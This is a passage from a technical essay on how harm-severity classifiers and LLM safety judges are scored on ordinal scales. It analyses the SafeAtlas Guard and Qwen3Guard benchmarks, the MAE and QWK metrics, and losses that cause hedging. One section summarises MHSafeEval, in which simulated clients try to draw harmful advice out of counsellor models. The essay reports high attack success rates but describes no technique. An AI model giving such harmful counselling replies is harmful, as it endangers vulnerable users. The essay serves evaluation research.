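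A middle level therefore indicates disagreement among the judges rather than moderate harm. A crude insult that all three judges flag goes to the top level, while a disguised request for help with a poisoning goes to a lower level if one judge misses it, even though it could lead to far greater harm.

Judges can also disagree for reasons that have little to do with risk. Qwen3Guard reads only text, so if a user attaches a photo of a bomb and asks how to build "this", it receives a harmless question while the other two judges also receive the photo. Qwen3Guard's middle level, "controversial", also comes from disagreement. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers split their training data in half, trained a strict and a lenient model on each half, and used each pair to label the other half. They labeled an example "controversial" when the two models disagreed.

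For images, by contrast, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o each assigned a level, and the researchers kept only the images given the same level by both. "Boundary uncertain" is therefore a level that both models assigned to an image, whereas for a request it means that the verdicts conflicted. The public *SafeAtlas-VL* dataset includes the three verdicts for each request and response, so other researchers can regroup them.

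### What a distance of two levels means

The rates from the two older datasets give the levels a rough meaning:

| Level | Requests called unsafe | Responses called unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safe core | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| 2. Safe leaning disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| 3. Boundary uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| 4. Unsafe leaning disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| 5. Unsafe core | 96.5% | 96.6% |

When a classifier rates a level 1 request as level 3, it treats an almost certainly safe request as about equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This two-level error concerns how likely the request is to count as unsafe, so an MAE of 0.5 on this scale doesn't measure how much harm the classifier overlooks.

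The steps between levels are also uneven. For requests, the rate rises by 34.7 percentage points from level 2 to level 3 but by only 11.8 from level 4 to level 5. MAE and QWK count both steps as one level. A two-level error from 5 to 3 covers 40.7 points, just 6 more than the single step from 2 to 3. An evaluator could replace the scores 1 to 5 with the rates, which would make MAE an average error in probability.

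Wang and colleagues cite the steadily rising rates as support for the order of the levels. But they used these rates to build the levels, so much of the rise was guaranteed. The source of the request rates is also unclear. In their comparison of datasets, they describe the requests in both BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL as unsafe by design, with no safe ones for contrast, but a rate of 2.7% requires many requests to be labelled safe.

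Better evidence comes from a comparison in which three annotators each judged 500 pairs of items, choosing the riskier item or calling a tie. When the labels were one level apart, the annotators chose the item with the higher label 61.8% of the time and the one with the lower label 15.8% of the time. When the labels were two or more levels apart, they chose the higher-labeled item 80.2% of the time and the lower-labeled one 5.8% of the time. The order of the levels is therefore broadly right, but even for labels at least two levels apart, annotators called a tie or chose the lower-labeled item about a fifth of the time.

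Other scales attach different meanings to their levels. The benchmark in *FlexGuard* (2026) uses severity tiers that six trained annotators assigned from written rubrics, so the distance between two tiers is meant to reflect a difference in harm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, grades responses on a four-level scale that combines severity with likelihood. The step from low to moderate reflects a higher likelihood of moderately severe harm, while the step from moderate to high can reflect greater severity or greater likelihood.

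*SEA-Guard* (2026), on a guard model for Southeast Asia, describes a five-level scale whose in-between levels express uncertainty. It gives the levels evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1, averages them using the model's probabilities, and calls anything from 0.33 to 0.66 "sensitive". If the model assigns an item a 50% probability of being safe and a 50% probability of being harmful, the item scores 0.5, the same as one assigned a 100% probability of being sensitive. A moderator would probably want to treat the two differently.

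### Results on the benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested their models on 2,000 requests, 2,000 responses and 1,000 images kept out of training. The requests and responses are spread evenly over the five levels, and the images almost evenly. The last column below gives the scores that a program would get by always answering "boundary uncertain", calculated from the number of items at each level.

| Measure | 2B model | 8B model | Always level 3 |
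|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.2% | 71.5% | 20.0% |
| Within-one accuracy | 94.3% | 96.6% | 60.0% |
| Distant errors | 283 | 170 | 2,000 |
| MAE | 0.376 | 0.326 | 1.200 |
| Unsafe-class F1, images | 50.0 | 73.5 | 66.7 |
| Unsafe-class F1, requests | 95.5 | 95.4 | 75.0 |
| Unsafe-class F1, responses | 92.7 | 93.2 | 75.0 |

A constant guess does much worse on this even mix of levels than on the Korean triage data, where it reached a within-one accuracy of 89.4%, so the 8B model's 96.6% is a real achievement. The model's errors add up to 1,630 levels. Each of its 1,425 wrong predictions is off by at least one level, and 170 of them are off by at least two, which accounts for 1,595 levels. The remaining 35 come from predictions that are three or four levels off, so there are between 18 and 35 of those.

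These figures measure how well the model reproduces the labels. The researchers also report that people checked 4,500 items and found 94.3% correct. That audit mainly covered whether images, requests and responses fitted together and matched their harm category, so the 94.3% is not an accuracy rate for the levels, which were tested in a separate check.

### Predictions closer to people than the labels are

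Five annotators assigned one of the five levels to each of 600 items, 200 of each kind, and the most common answer for each item became the human reference. Wang and colleagues compared this reference with the original labels and the 8B model's predictions. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

| Compared with people | Original labels | 8B predictions |
|---|---|---|
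| Exact agreement | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Within-one accuracy | 83.8% | 91.7% |
| MAE | 0.655 | 0.510 |
| QWK | 0.734 | 0.806 |
| Errors of two levels | 86 to 91 | 35 to 42 |
| Errors of three or four levels | 6 to 11 | 8 to 15 |

The model learned from labels made in the same way as the original labels, yet it agrees with people more often than those labels do. This can happen because some variation in the labels is accidental. A judge may miss a harmful request because of an odd phrase but catch a similar request without it. The model can't predict these errors, so it learns the typical verdict for that kind of request. It also receives the image, which Qwen3Guard did not.

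The higher QWK comes from smaller errors, not from predictions clustered near the middle of the scale. Such clustering would avoid distant errors without any extra knowledge, but it would also reduce the spread of the predictions, and with it the squared distance expected by chance. That distance is about 4.0 for the labels and between 4.0 and 4.1 for the predictions. The improvement is almost entirely in two-level errors, and there is no sign that the worst errors became rarer.

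Chance is also an unlikely explanation. The predictions match people on 44 more items than the labels do. If predictions and labels differ on about 29% of the 600 items, as they do on the benchmark, a gap of 44 is more than three standard errors.

The result undermines the benchmark as a way of ranking models. A model that always agreed with the human annotators would have an accuracy of about 52.5% and an MAE of about 0.655 against the original labels, so it would rank well below the 2B model. These figures are rough because images make up a third of the human check but a fifth of the benchmark. Beyond a certain point, a model can raise its score only by reproducing the judges' mistakes. The 8B model has probably learned some of them already, since its QWK is 0.806 against the human annotators but would be about 0.89 against the labels if its predictions are spread as widely as the labels.

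The human reference is also imperfect, because one person cannot produce a disagreement between three judges. An annotator who chooses "boundary uncertain" may be unsure, or may simply consider the item moderately harmful. Some of the mismatch with the labels therefore arises because the annotators were answering a different question. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the five annotators agreed, although this would test the scale directly, because people ought to disagree most about the items labelled as disputed. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), which deals with the severity of cyberbullying, describes keeping this information by recording the share of annotators who chose each level, such as 60% moderate and 40% severe, instead of a single answer.

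Labels that indicate disagreement can still be useful for training. Models trained on only the two unanimous levels had an average F1 of about 68 on eleven outside tests, compared with about 78 for models trained on all five levels. Part of that gain may come from having more examples, since the two-level version leaves out every disputed item.

### What pooling hides

The 2B and 8B models have similar within-one accuracies, at 94.3% and 96.6%, and nearly the same F1 on requests and responses. On images, their F1 scores are 50.0 and 73.5, respectively. Half of the test images count as unsafe, so labeling every image unsafe would give an F1 of 66.7, which is higher than the 2B model's score. With an F1 of 50.0, the 2B model missed at least a third of the 500 unsafe images, and as many as two thirds if it raised no false alarms.

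This is hard to see in the pooled figures because images are only a fifth of the benchmark. The 2B model is off by two or more levels on 113 more items than the 8B model, which is 2.3% of all 5,000 items. If all 113 were images, they would be 11.3% of the images. Within-one accuracy also leaves out the most important error here, which is rating an unsafe image as safe. Level 3 counts as unsafe and level 2 as safe, but within-one accuracy treats a level 3 image rated as level 2 as a correct prediction.

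Model size doesn't fully explain the pattern, since the 4B model scores 77.0 on images, higher than the 8B model. On two outside image benchmarks, the 2B model comes close to the 8B model, with F1 scores of 67.5 and 68.7 compared with 68.4 and 71.7. The difference may come from where the researchers drew the line between safe and unsafe.

### Turning five levels into safe and unsafe

SafeAtlas Guard gives each level a probability. If $\mu$ is the average level under those probabilities, its risk score is

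$$s = 100 \times \frac{\mu - 1}{4}.$$

Each level is worth 25 points, so an item that is certainly level 1 scores 0 and one that is certainly level 3 scores 50. To call an item safe or unsafe, the researchers compare its score with a cut. The cut is 40 on their own benchmark, slightly above the midpoint between levels 2 and 3, and 25 and 20 on the two outside image benchmarks. If the 2B model gives many unsafe images scores between 20 and 40, it would do well on the outside benchmarks and badly on the researchers' own. A lower cut might then recover much of the lost recall but cause more false alarms.

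The published cutoffs range from 20 to 65, and *SafeAtlas Guard 4B*, the documentation for the middle-sized model, lists cutoffs from 15 to 75. A score of 30 can be unsafe on one benchmark and safe on another. Wang and colleagues chose each cutoff to maximise F1 on validation data, which is sounder than choosing it by looking at the test items, as Krishnan and colleagues did with moderation scores for suicide posts. However, an organisation deploying the model has to choose a cutoff before it knows which benchmark its users' content resembles.

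Qwen3Guard's scores can change a lot depending on whether controversial items count as unsafe, as in its strict mode, or safe, as in its loose mode. For the largest version, switching from strict to loose raises F1 on the OpenAI Moderation prompts from 68.8 to 81.3 and lowers it on the Aegis prompts from 91.4 to 76.0. Its developers report an average F1 of 90.0 over seven English prompt benchmarks, using whichever mode did better on each. With one mode throughout, the average is 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose, both below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival classifier.

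The cut also makes the reference labels less certain, because every item at level 3, the middle level, counts as unsafe in the SafeAtlas benchmark, while only about half of such items are labeled unsafe in the older datasets. If the same rates hold for the benchmark, about 21% of the requests and 26% of the responses above the cut would be safe by the older datasets' standards. An F1 of 95 on requests shows that the model can predict the three judges' combined verdict, which is easier than identifying harmful content.

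### A five-point harm scale checked at one cut

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used a scale that does refer to severity. It tested how eight language models behave as mental-health counsellors. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played clients who try to draw out harmful replies, and also rated the conversations from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (severe harm). An attack counted as successful if it scored 2 or more, and between 91.4% and 99.7% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

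To check the judge, two experts read 100 dialogues and decided whether each was harmful, with neutral verdicts left out. They did not use the five-point scale. The published percentages are enough to recover the counts:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Both experts said harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues compared | 91 | 90 | 86 |
| Judge and experts: harmful | 75 | 63 | 59 |
| Judge only: harmful | 5 | 14 | 16 |
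| Experts only: harmful | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither: harmful | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Agreement | 86.8% | 80.0% | 77.9% |
| Kappa | 0.327 | 0.387 | 0.342 |
| Agreement if always "harmful" | 90.1% | 74.4% | 72.1% |

The researchers describe this as strong alignment, and the judge flagged more than 91% of the dialogues that the experts called harmful. Kappa is low partly because most dialogues were harmful, the base-rate effect explained in the ambulance section. But the judge also flagged 5 of the 9 dialogues that expert A considered harmless and 14 of the 23 that expert B considered harmless. A program that called every dialogue harmful would have agreed with expert A more often than the judge did. These false alarms matter because the study reports failure rates above 90%.

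The check also doesn't measure whether the judge chose correctly among levels 2 to 5. If the judge had assigned those four scores at random among the dialogues it flagged, every figure in the table would be the same. The study's examples suggest that the upper levels need checking. In one at level 4, a client says that herbal supplements work as well as antidepressants, and the counsellor replies that some people do prefer natural approaches. Nearly the same exchange appears in the appendix at level 2, but the counsellor also asks what draws the client to that option, and the client no longer says that a doctor prescribed the medication. Those details might justify a difference, but only ratings by several clinicians on the full scale could show whether it should be two levels. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), on safety in spoken dialogues, describes a check of this kind, which measures agreement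 on severity from 0 to 5 using QWK among other statistics.

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), people rated AI responses on a five-point harm scale. They disagreed most often between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and there were almost no extreme disagreements. A cut between levels 1 and 2 therefore falls where raters disagreed most often, and it turns these small differences into disagreements about whether the system failed.

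When Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite re-judged the counsellors' replies as harmful or harmless, it agreed with GPT-4o mini, the original judge, on 41% to 62% of them, depending on the counsellor model. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4o mini doesn't favour models from its own developer, because agreement was slightly lower for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (60%) than for Google's Gemini 2.5 (62%). The evidence is weak, because agreement was lower still for the other six models. Two judges that agree about half the time on a yes-or-no question cannot both be reliable, so the reported failure rates, which depend on GPT-4o mini's judgements, are uncertain.

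### Do people and models use the levels as levels?

Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing, can show whether the answers on a rating scale behave like ordered steps. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied it to hate speech. Their data come from a collection of 50,070 social media comments rated by 11,143 people. The raters answered ten questions, from whether a comment is respectful to whether it calls for genocide. Nine language models answered the same questions about some of the comments.

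The method models the choice between two neighbouring answers, $k-1$ and $k$, where higher numbers are more hateful:

$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k.$$

Here $\theta$ is how hateful the comment is, $\delta$ is how extreme the question is, $\alpha$ is how reluctant the rater is to choose hateful answers, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for moving up to answer $k$. Let $x = \theta - \delta - \alpha$. Answer $k$ is more likely than the one below it when $x$ is greater than $\tau_k$, and more likely than the one above it when $x$ is less than $\tau_{k+1}$, so it is the most likely answer when $x$ is between the two thresholds. If $\tau_{k+1}$ is lower than $\tau_k$, answer $k$ is never the most likely one for any comment, but MAE and QWK would still count it as a full step.

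The collection's creators found that many answers did not work as separate steps for human raters, so they merged those answers. The table shows how many answers remained for each question, along with the average QWK between the nine models and the median human answer.

| Question | Average QWK | Answers offered | Answers left after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.920 | 5 | 5 |
| Sentiment | 0.896 | 5 | 5 |
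| Insult | 0.874 | 5 | 4 |
| Violence | 0.872 | 5 | 2 |
| Attack or defend | 0.818 | 5 | 4 |
| Status | 0.815 | 5 | 2 |
| Genocide | 0.791 | 5 | 2 |
| Humiliate | 0.764 | 5 | 3 |
| Dehumanize | 0.728 | 5 | 2 |
| Hate speech | 0.700 | 3 | 2 |

The ten values average 0.82, but reporting only the average would hide that agreement is lowest on whether a comment is hate speech, the question a content moderator would most want answered. All ten values come from the same 70 comments, so the choice of comments can't explain why they differ, though the mix of answers still varies between questions. With only 70 comments, small differences between the values are weak evidence that agreement really differs.

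The violence question has a QWK of 0.872, but the human answers supported only two levels. The models' thresholds were also out of order for violence, genocide and dehumanisation. Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that high agreement cannot establish that a rating scale works. Raters can agree well by using the two ends of the scale consistently, even if they use the levels in between inconsistently.

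How the models differ from people also depends on the question. Overall, all nine models chose hateful answers more readily than the median human rater. For the same comment and question, Llama 3.3 70B, the most ready to choose hateful answers, had about three times the odds of GPT-5.4, the most lenient, of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers. But on questions about violence, genocide and dehumanisation, the models were generally more reluctant than their overall tendency would predict. In one case, 65% of people judged a profane comment telling an immigrant to learn the language to be dehumanising, compared with 22% of the models' ratings. The researchers suggest that models read the severe questions more literally and apply "hate speech" more broadly. A single correction for strictness would therefore make the ratings more accurate on one kind of question but less accurate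 on the other.

Raters who differ only in strictness can assign different levels but still rank items in the same order. Four annotators in *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, had median harm ratings that ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. MAE and QWK penalise differences in strictness, while rank correlation ignores them. The ranking may be enough to decide which harms to work on first, but a filter that blocks everything at level 3 or above would block different content depending on which annotator's ratings it followed.

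Strictness can also vary with the subject of a comment. Sachdeva and Boudol found that all nine models labeled comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than their overall tendency predicted, and generally did so less readily for comments about gay people. A QWK pooled over all the comments would not show this, so an evaluator would need to compare the direction of the errors for each group.

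## Training on ordinal losses and predictions that drift to the middle

Developers use MAE and QWK to build systems as well as to judge them. Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, and an ordinal loss grows with the distance between the prediction and the reference label. Developers also choose settings or a final model by their MAE or QWK scores. Both practices can push predictions towards the middle of the scale, because a middle prediction is never very far from the reference label.

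### The best answer under each measure

Most classifiers give each level a probability, and a separate rule turns the probabilities into one answer. Suppose a classifier gives a case on a five-level scale a probability of 0.45 for level 1 (safe), 0.10 for level 3 and 0.45 for level 5 (critical). If these probabilities are right, the possible answers compare as follows.

| Answer | Chance of being right | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
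|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.45 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| Level 2 | 0 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Level 3 | 0.10 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Level 4 | 0 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Level 5 | 0.45 | 2.0 | 7.6 |

Predicting level 3 gives the lowest expected error by both distance measures, although the case has a 90% chance of being either safe or critical. Choosing a middle level to avoid a large error is called hedging. Predicting level 1 or level 5 would give higher expected accuracy, and if each level of under-estimation were weighted ten times as heavily as each level of over-estimation, level 5 would have the lowest expected weighted error.

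The most probable level maximises accuracy, the median minimises absolute error, and the mean, rounded to the nearest level, minimises squared error. The median minimises absolute error because raising the answer by one level adds one level of error if the case belongs at the current level or below, and removes one if it belongs above. Raising the answer therefore helps as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, which stops being true at the median. Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort (2014) give a formal proof in *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods*. The expected squared error is the variance of the case's probability distribution plus the squared distance from the answer to the distribution's mean. Only the second part depends on the answer, so the level nearest the mean is best.

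Squared error pulls predictions towards the middle more strongly than absolute error does. If the probabilities in the example were 0.51, 0.10 and 0.39, the median would be level 1, so calling the case safe would minimise the expected absolute error despite a 39% chance that the case is critical. The mean would be 2.76, so predicting level 3 would still minimise the expected squared error.

A developer can improve a model's score without changing the model, by changing the rule that turns its outputs into a prediction. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, had language models predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews. They sampled 16 answers and took a weighted median instead of using each model's usual single answer. MAE fell from 0.495 to 0.474 for the smallest model and from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest.

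The same applies when the reference is a group of people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proves that the best possible AI judge predicts the annotators' majority vote when scored by accuracy, and their average rating when scored by root mean square error. If half the annotators rate a post 1 and half rate it 5, the best judge under root mean square error predicts 3, a rating no annotator chose.

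### Losses that distort the probabilities

A developer can replace a decision rule later, but training on an ordinal loss can remove the information that a better rule would need. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (Haas and Hüllermeier, 2025) illustrates this with a case that is equally likely to be at any of three levels. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct level. Its average is lowest when the model gives each level its true probability, which here is one third.

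Now suppose the loss is the average distance between the reference label and a level drawn from the model's probabilities. Drawing either end level gives an average distance of 1, while drawing the middle level gives 2/3. The loss is therefore lowest when the model puts all its probability on the middle level, even though all three levels are equally likely. In the five-level example, the same loss would lead to a confident prediction of level 3, which would give a nurse no sign that the patient might be critical.

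Haas and Hüllermeier add that many ordinal losses favour probability distributions with a single peak. A single peak is reasonable when the levels divide up a continuous quantity, such as age. They find it arbitrary when the levels record an assessor's judgement, as triage and suicide-risk levels do.

*Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* compares six losses, and its results are consistent with this concern. With one type of network, an ordinal loss labelled CE-E had the best accuracy (0.789), MAE (0.310) and QWK (0.824). But its AUC, which measures how well the model's probabilities rank cases, was lower than that of plain cross-entropy (0.823 compared with 0.896).

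Ordinal losses reduce distant errors. In *Classifying Phonotrauma Severity from Vocal Fold Images with Soft Ordinal Regression*, an ordinal loss led to fewer two-level errors than cross-entropy when both used the full spread of the clinicians' ratings. The model trained with the ordinal loss did worst on severe damage, with a recall of 62%, and usually rated the severe cases it missed as moderate. Few of the severe images can have been borderline, since 24 of the 36 were in the data because three specialists had all rated the damage severe. The researchers selected each model by its validation MAE, which gives severe cases no extra weight.

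### Why QWK has no best answer for a single case

MAE and mean squared error are averages over cases, so choosing the best prediction for each case separately also gives the best overall score. In QWK, the squared distance expected by chance depends on all the predictions together, so the best prediction for one case depends on what the system predicts for the others.

The chance term works against hedging. In the notation of the first section, a prediction $p$ contributes $\sigma_r^2 + (p - \mu_r)^2$ to the expected squared distance, so predictions far from the average reference level $\mu_r$ make it larger. Changing one prediction among many raises QWK if the observed squared distance grows by less than $1 - \kappa$ times the growth in the expected one, where $\kappa$ is the QWK of the whole set. The best answer for a case with true level $y$ therefore minimises

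$$E(y-p)^2 - (1-\kappa)(p-\mu_r)^2.$$

If $m$ is the mean of the case's probabilities and answers can be fractions, the solution is

$$p - \mu_r = \frac{m - \mu_r}{\kappa}.$$

Minimizing squared error alone would give $p = m$. Maximizing QWK moves $p$ further from the average reference level than $m$ is, by a factor of $1/\kappa$, the same factor that Vaughn and Justice found for linear models.

In the five-level example, $m$ is 3. If the average reference level is 2 and the system's QWK is 0.5, the best answer moves from level 3 to level 4. If the average reference level is also 3, the best answer stays at 3 whatever the QWK. The chance term corrects a general shrinking of predictions towards the average, but it doesn't help with a case in the middle that is probably either safe or critical.

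For example, when half the cases in a set are at level 2 and half are at level 4, one system might predict level 3 for all of them, and another might predict 1 for the level 2 cases and 5 for the level 4 cases. Both have an MAE and a mean squared error of 1, but the first has a QWK of 0 and the second has a QWK of 0.8. *Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square Error* (2019) proves that these are the lowest and highest possible values for that mean squared error. The concordance correlation coefficient has the same formula as QWK but also applies to continuous data. For a given mean squared error, it is highest when the errors stretch predictions away from the mean in proportion to the true values' distance from it, and lowest when they shrink predictions towards it.

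Vallejos (2026), in *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables*, writes the concordance coefficient as the Pearson correlation multiplied by a second factor, which is 1 only when the predictions have the same mean and variance as the reference values. Kim, Luta and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Agreement Linear Prediction via the Concordance Correlation Coefficient*, suggest using the linear predictions that maximise this coefficient when the goal is high agreement. These predictions are more spread out than those that minimise squared error. For risk levels, the extra spread can lead to under-estimating risk, as in the example above, where the system with a QWK of 0.8 rates every level 2 case as level 1.

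### A loss that penalises the middle level

Kandel (2026), in *Adaptive Margin Ordinal Loss*, tested a loss designed to stop hedging. It starts from a bell-shaped target centred on the true level and measures how far the model's probabilities are from that target, level by level. It then multiplies each level's term by a weight. With the levels numbered from 0 to $K-1$ and a midpoint of $c = (K-1)/2$, the weight for level $k$ when the true level is $y$ is

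$$m(k,y) = 1 + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{|k-c|}{c}\right)\frac{|y-c|}{c}.$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls the strength of the penalty, and Kandel's main tests use $\alpha = 1$. On a seven-level scale, if the true level is the lowest, the weight is 2 at the middle level and falls steadily to 1 at both ends. If the true level is the middle one, every weight is 1.

Kandel measures hedging as the share of cases truly at the lowest or highest level for which the model predicts exactly the middle level. Where such cases are rare, a broader version includes the two lowest and the two highest levels. The table uses the broader version and gives averages over five random seeds. The "best other loss" is the better of two existing ordinal losses.

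| Data set | QWK, cross-entropy | QWK, best other loss | QWK, new loss | Hedging, cross-entropy | Hedging, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.860 | 0.867 | 0.871 | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Red wine quality | 0.531 | 0.554 | 0.574 | 22.9% | 21.1% |
| White wine quality | 0.530 | 0.577 | 0.594 | 33.4% | 13.7% |
| Abalone age | 0.693 | 0.731 | 0.735 | 10.0% | 5.5% |

These four data sets contain artificial data, wine ratings, and the ages of shellfish estimated from their measurements. None is a safety data set. The new loss has the highest QWK on all four, but on two of them it beats the best existing loss by only 0.004.

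Most of the rise in QWK to 0.735 on the abalone data probably comes from the bell-shaped target rather than the weights. When Kandel applied the weights directly to cross-entropy, the share of lowest- and highest-level cases predicted at the middle fell from 7.4% to 3.2%, but QWK rose only from 0.693 to 0.700. Training with the bell-shaped target and $\alpha$ set to 0 would test this explanation, but the published comparisons don't include it.

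Kandel's explanation of why cross-entropy leads to hedging is also doubtful. Kandel argues that the middle level minimises expected loss when penalties depend on distance, but cross-entropy ignores distance. Hedging more likely occurs because the inputs don't clearly separate the extreme cases and because middle levels are often more common, as in the synthetic data, where about 34% of cases are at the middle level. On the abalone data, where the levels are roughly equal in size, cross-entropy's rate is 7.4%, about half the 14% that random guessing among seven levels would give.

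A variant of the loss adds weight only to the levels between the true one and the middle, including the middle. On the abalone data, it cut the hedging rate to zero in all five runs, but its QWK was 0.726, compared with 0.735 for the main version. Kandel's recommendation of the variant for safety-critical uses is premature, because it adds no extra penalty when the model moves probability to the opposite end of the scale, and confusing the two ends is the most dangerous error a risk classifier can make.

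A hedging rate of zero is also weak evidence of accuracy on its own, because a program could achieve it by always predicting the lowest level or by placing every extreme case in a level next to the middle. Kandel notes that the variant makes the model less certain overall without necessarily moving probability to the correct extreme. Recall for the extreme levels would show whether the model had become better at recognising them, but the study's tables don't include it.

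QWK cannot replace that check, because on both the red wine and abalone data, one of the existing ordinal losses had a higher QWK than cross-entropy but also a higher hedging rate.

### How to detect the drift

Predictions can also drift to the middle when the system hasn't been trained on the task. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had language models score drawings from the Clock Drawing Test, which clinicians use to screen for cognitive impairment. Scores run from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (an accurate clock). The 597 test drawings were spread almost evenly over the six scores.

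OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 92% of the drawings within one level of the correct score, compared with 91% for the best image model trained on the task. But its recall was only 35% for the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and it scored 57 of them as 1. Its recall was only 22% for the 100 drawings that deserved a 5, and it scored 60 of them as 4. It gave a 5 to more drawings that deserved a 4 (26) than drawings that deserved a 5 (22). Adding 30 scored examples to the prompt raised recall to 41% for a score of 0 and 52% for a score of 5.

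Recall at the two extreme levels is the most direct check for hedging. A second check is to compare the base rates of the predictions with those of the reference labels. GPT-5, for example, gave too few scores of 0 and 5 and too many of 1 and 4. But similar base rates don't prove that the predictions are accurate, since shuffling the reference labels would leave their base rates unchanged.

Some movement towards the middle is unavoidable, because a wrong prediction for a case at the lowest level can only be too high. Systems are therefore best compared on the same cases. Errors towards the centre made up 34.0% of GPT-5's predictions and 25.6% of the trained model's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models may have learned from human raters to avoid extreme scores, but did not test this.

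The harm from this drift depends on which scores people use to make decisions. Zhang and colleagues worry that it affects screening decisions, but their rule counts any score of 3 or below as impaired, so scoring a 0 as a 1, or a 5 as a 4, doesn't change the result. Other errors do change it, including GPT-5's scores of 3 or lower for 18 accurate drawings. The drift at the bottom of the scale would matter a great deal in a clinic that gave urgent appointments only to patients with a score of 0.

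### Judging a system on measures it was not tuned on

After developers tune a system on a measure, a good score on that measure is weaker evidence that the system is good. The score may have improved through a change with no practical value, such as moving uncertain cases to level 3. Choosing the best of many versions on the same data also favours versions that were lucky on those cases. Switching to another single measure replaces one weakness with another. Macro-averaged MAE, for example, gives rare extreme levels more weight, but the middle level is still its best constant answer. Developers who tune on MAE or QWK can judge the result by recall and precision at the dangerous levels, on cases not used for tuning.

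*Extreme-value forest fire prediction* (Caron, Noura and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard this separation can be in practice. Its models predicted fire risk in French departments on five levels, from no fire to extreme. A loss based on weighted kappa gave the best overall results and raised intersection over union by more than 0.1 on the most extreme levels. Intersection over union is the number of cases correctly placed at a level divided by the number that either belong there or were predicted there. These results are better evidence for safety uses than results on wine, although the rarest fires remained hard to predict.

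But Caron and colleagues also used intersection over union to decide how many days without fires to keep in the training data, so their main result uses the same measure they tuned for. They list 2022 to 2024 as the validation period and 2023 as the test year. Unless this is a misprint, they chose their settings partly on fires that were also in the test set.
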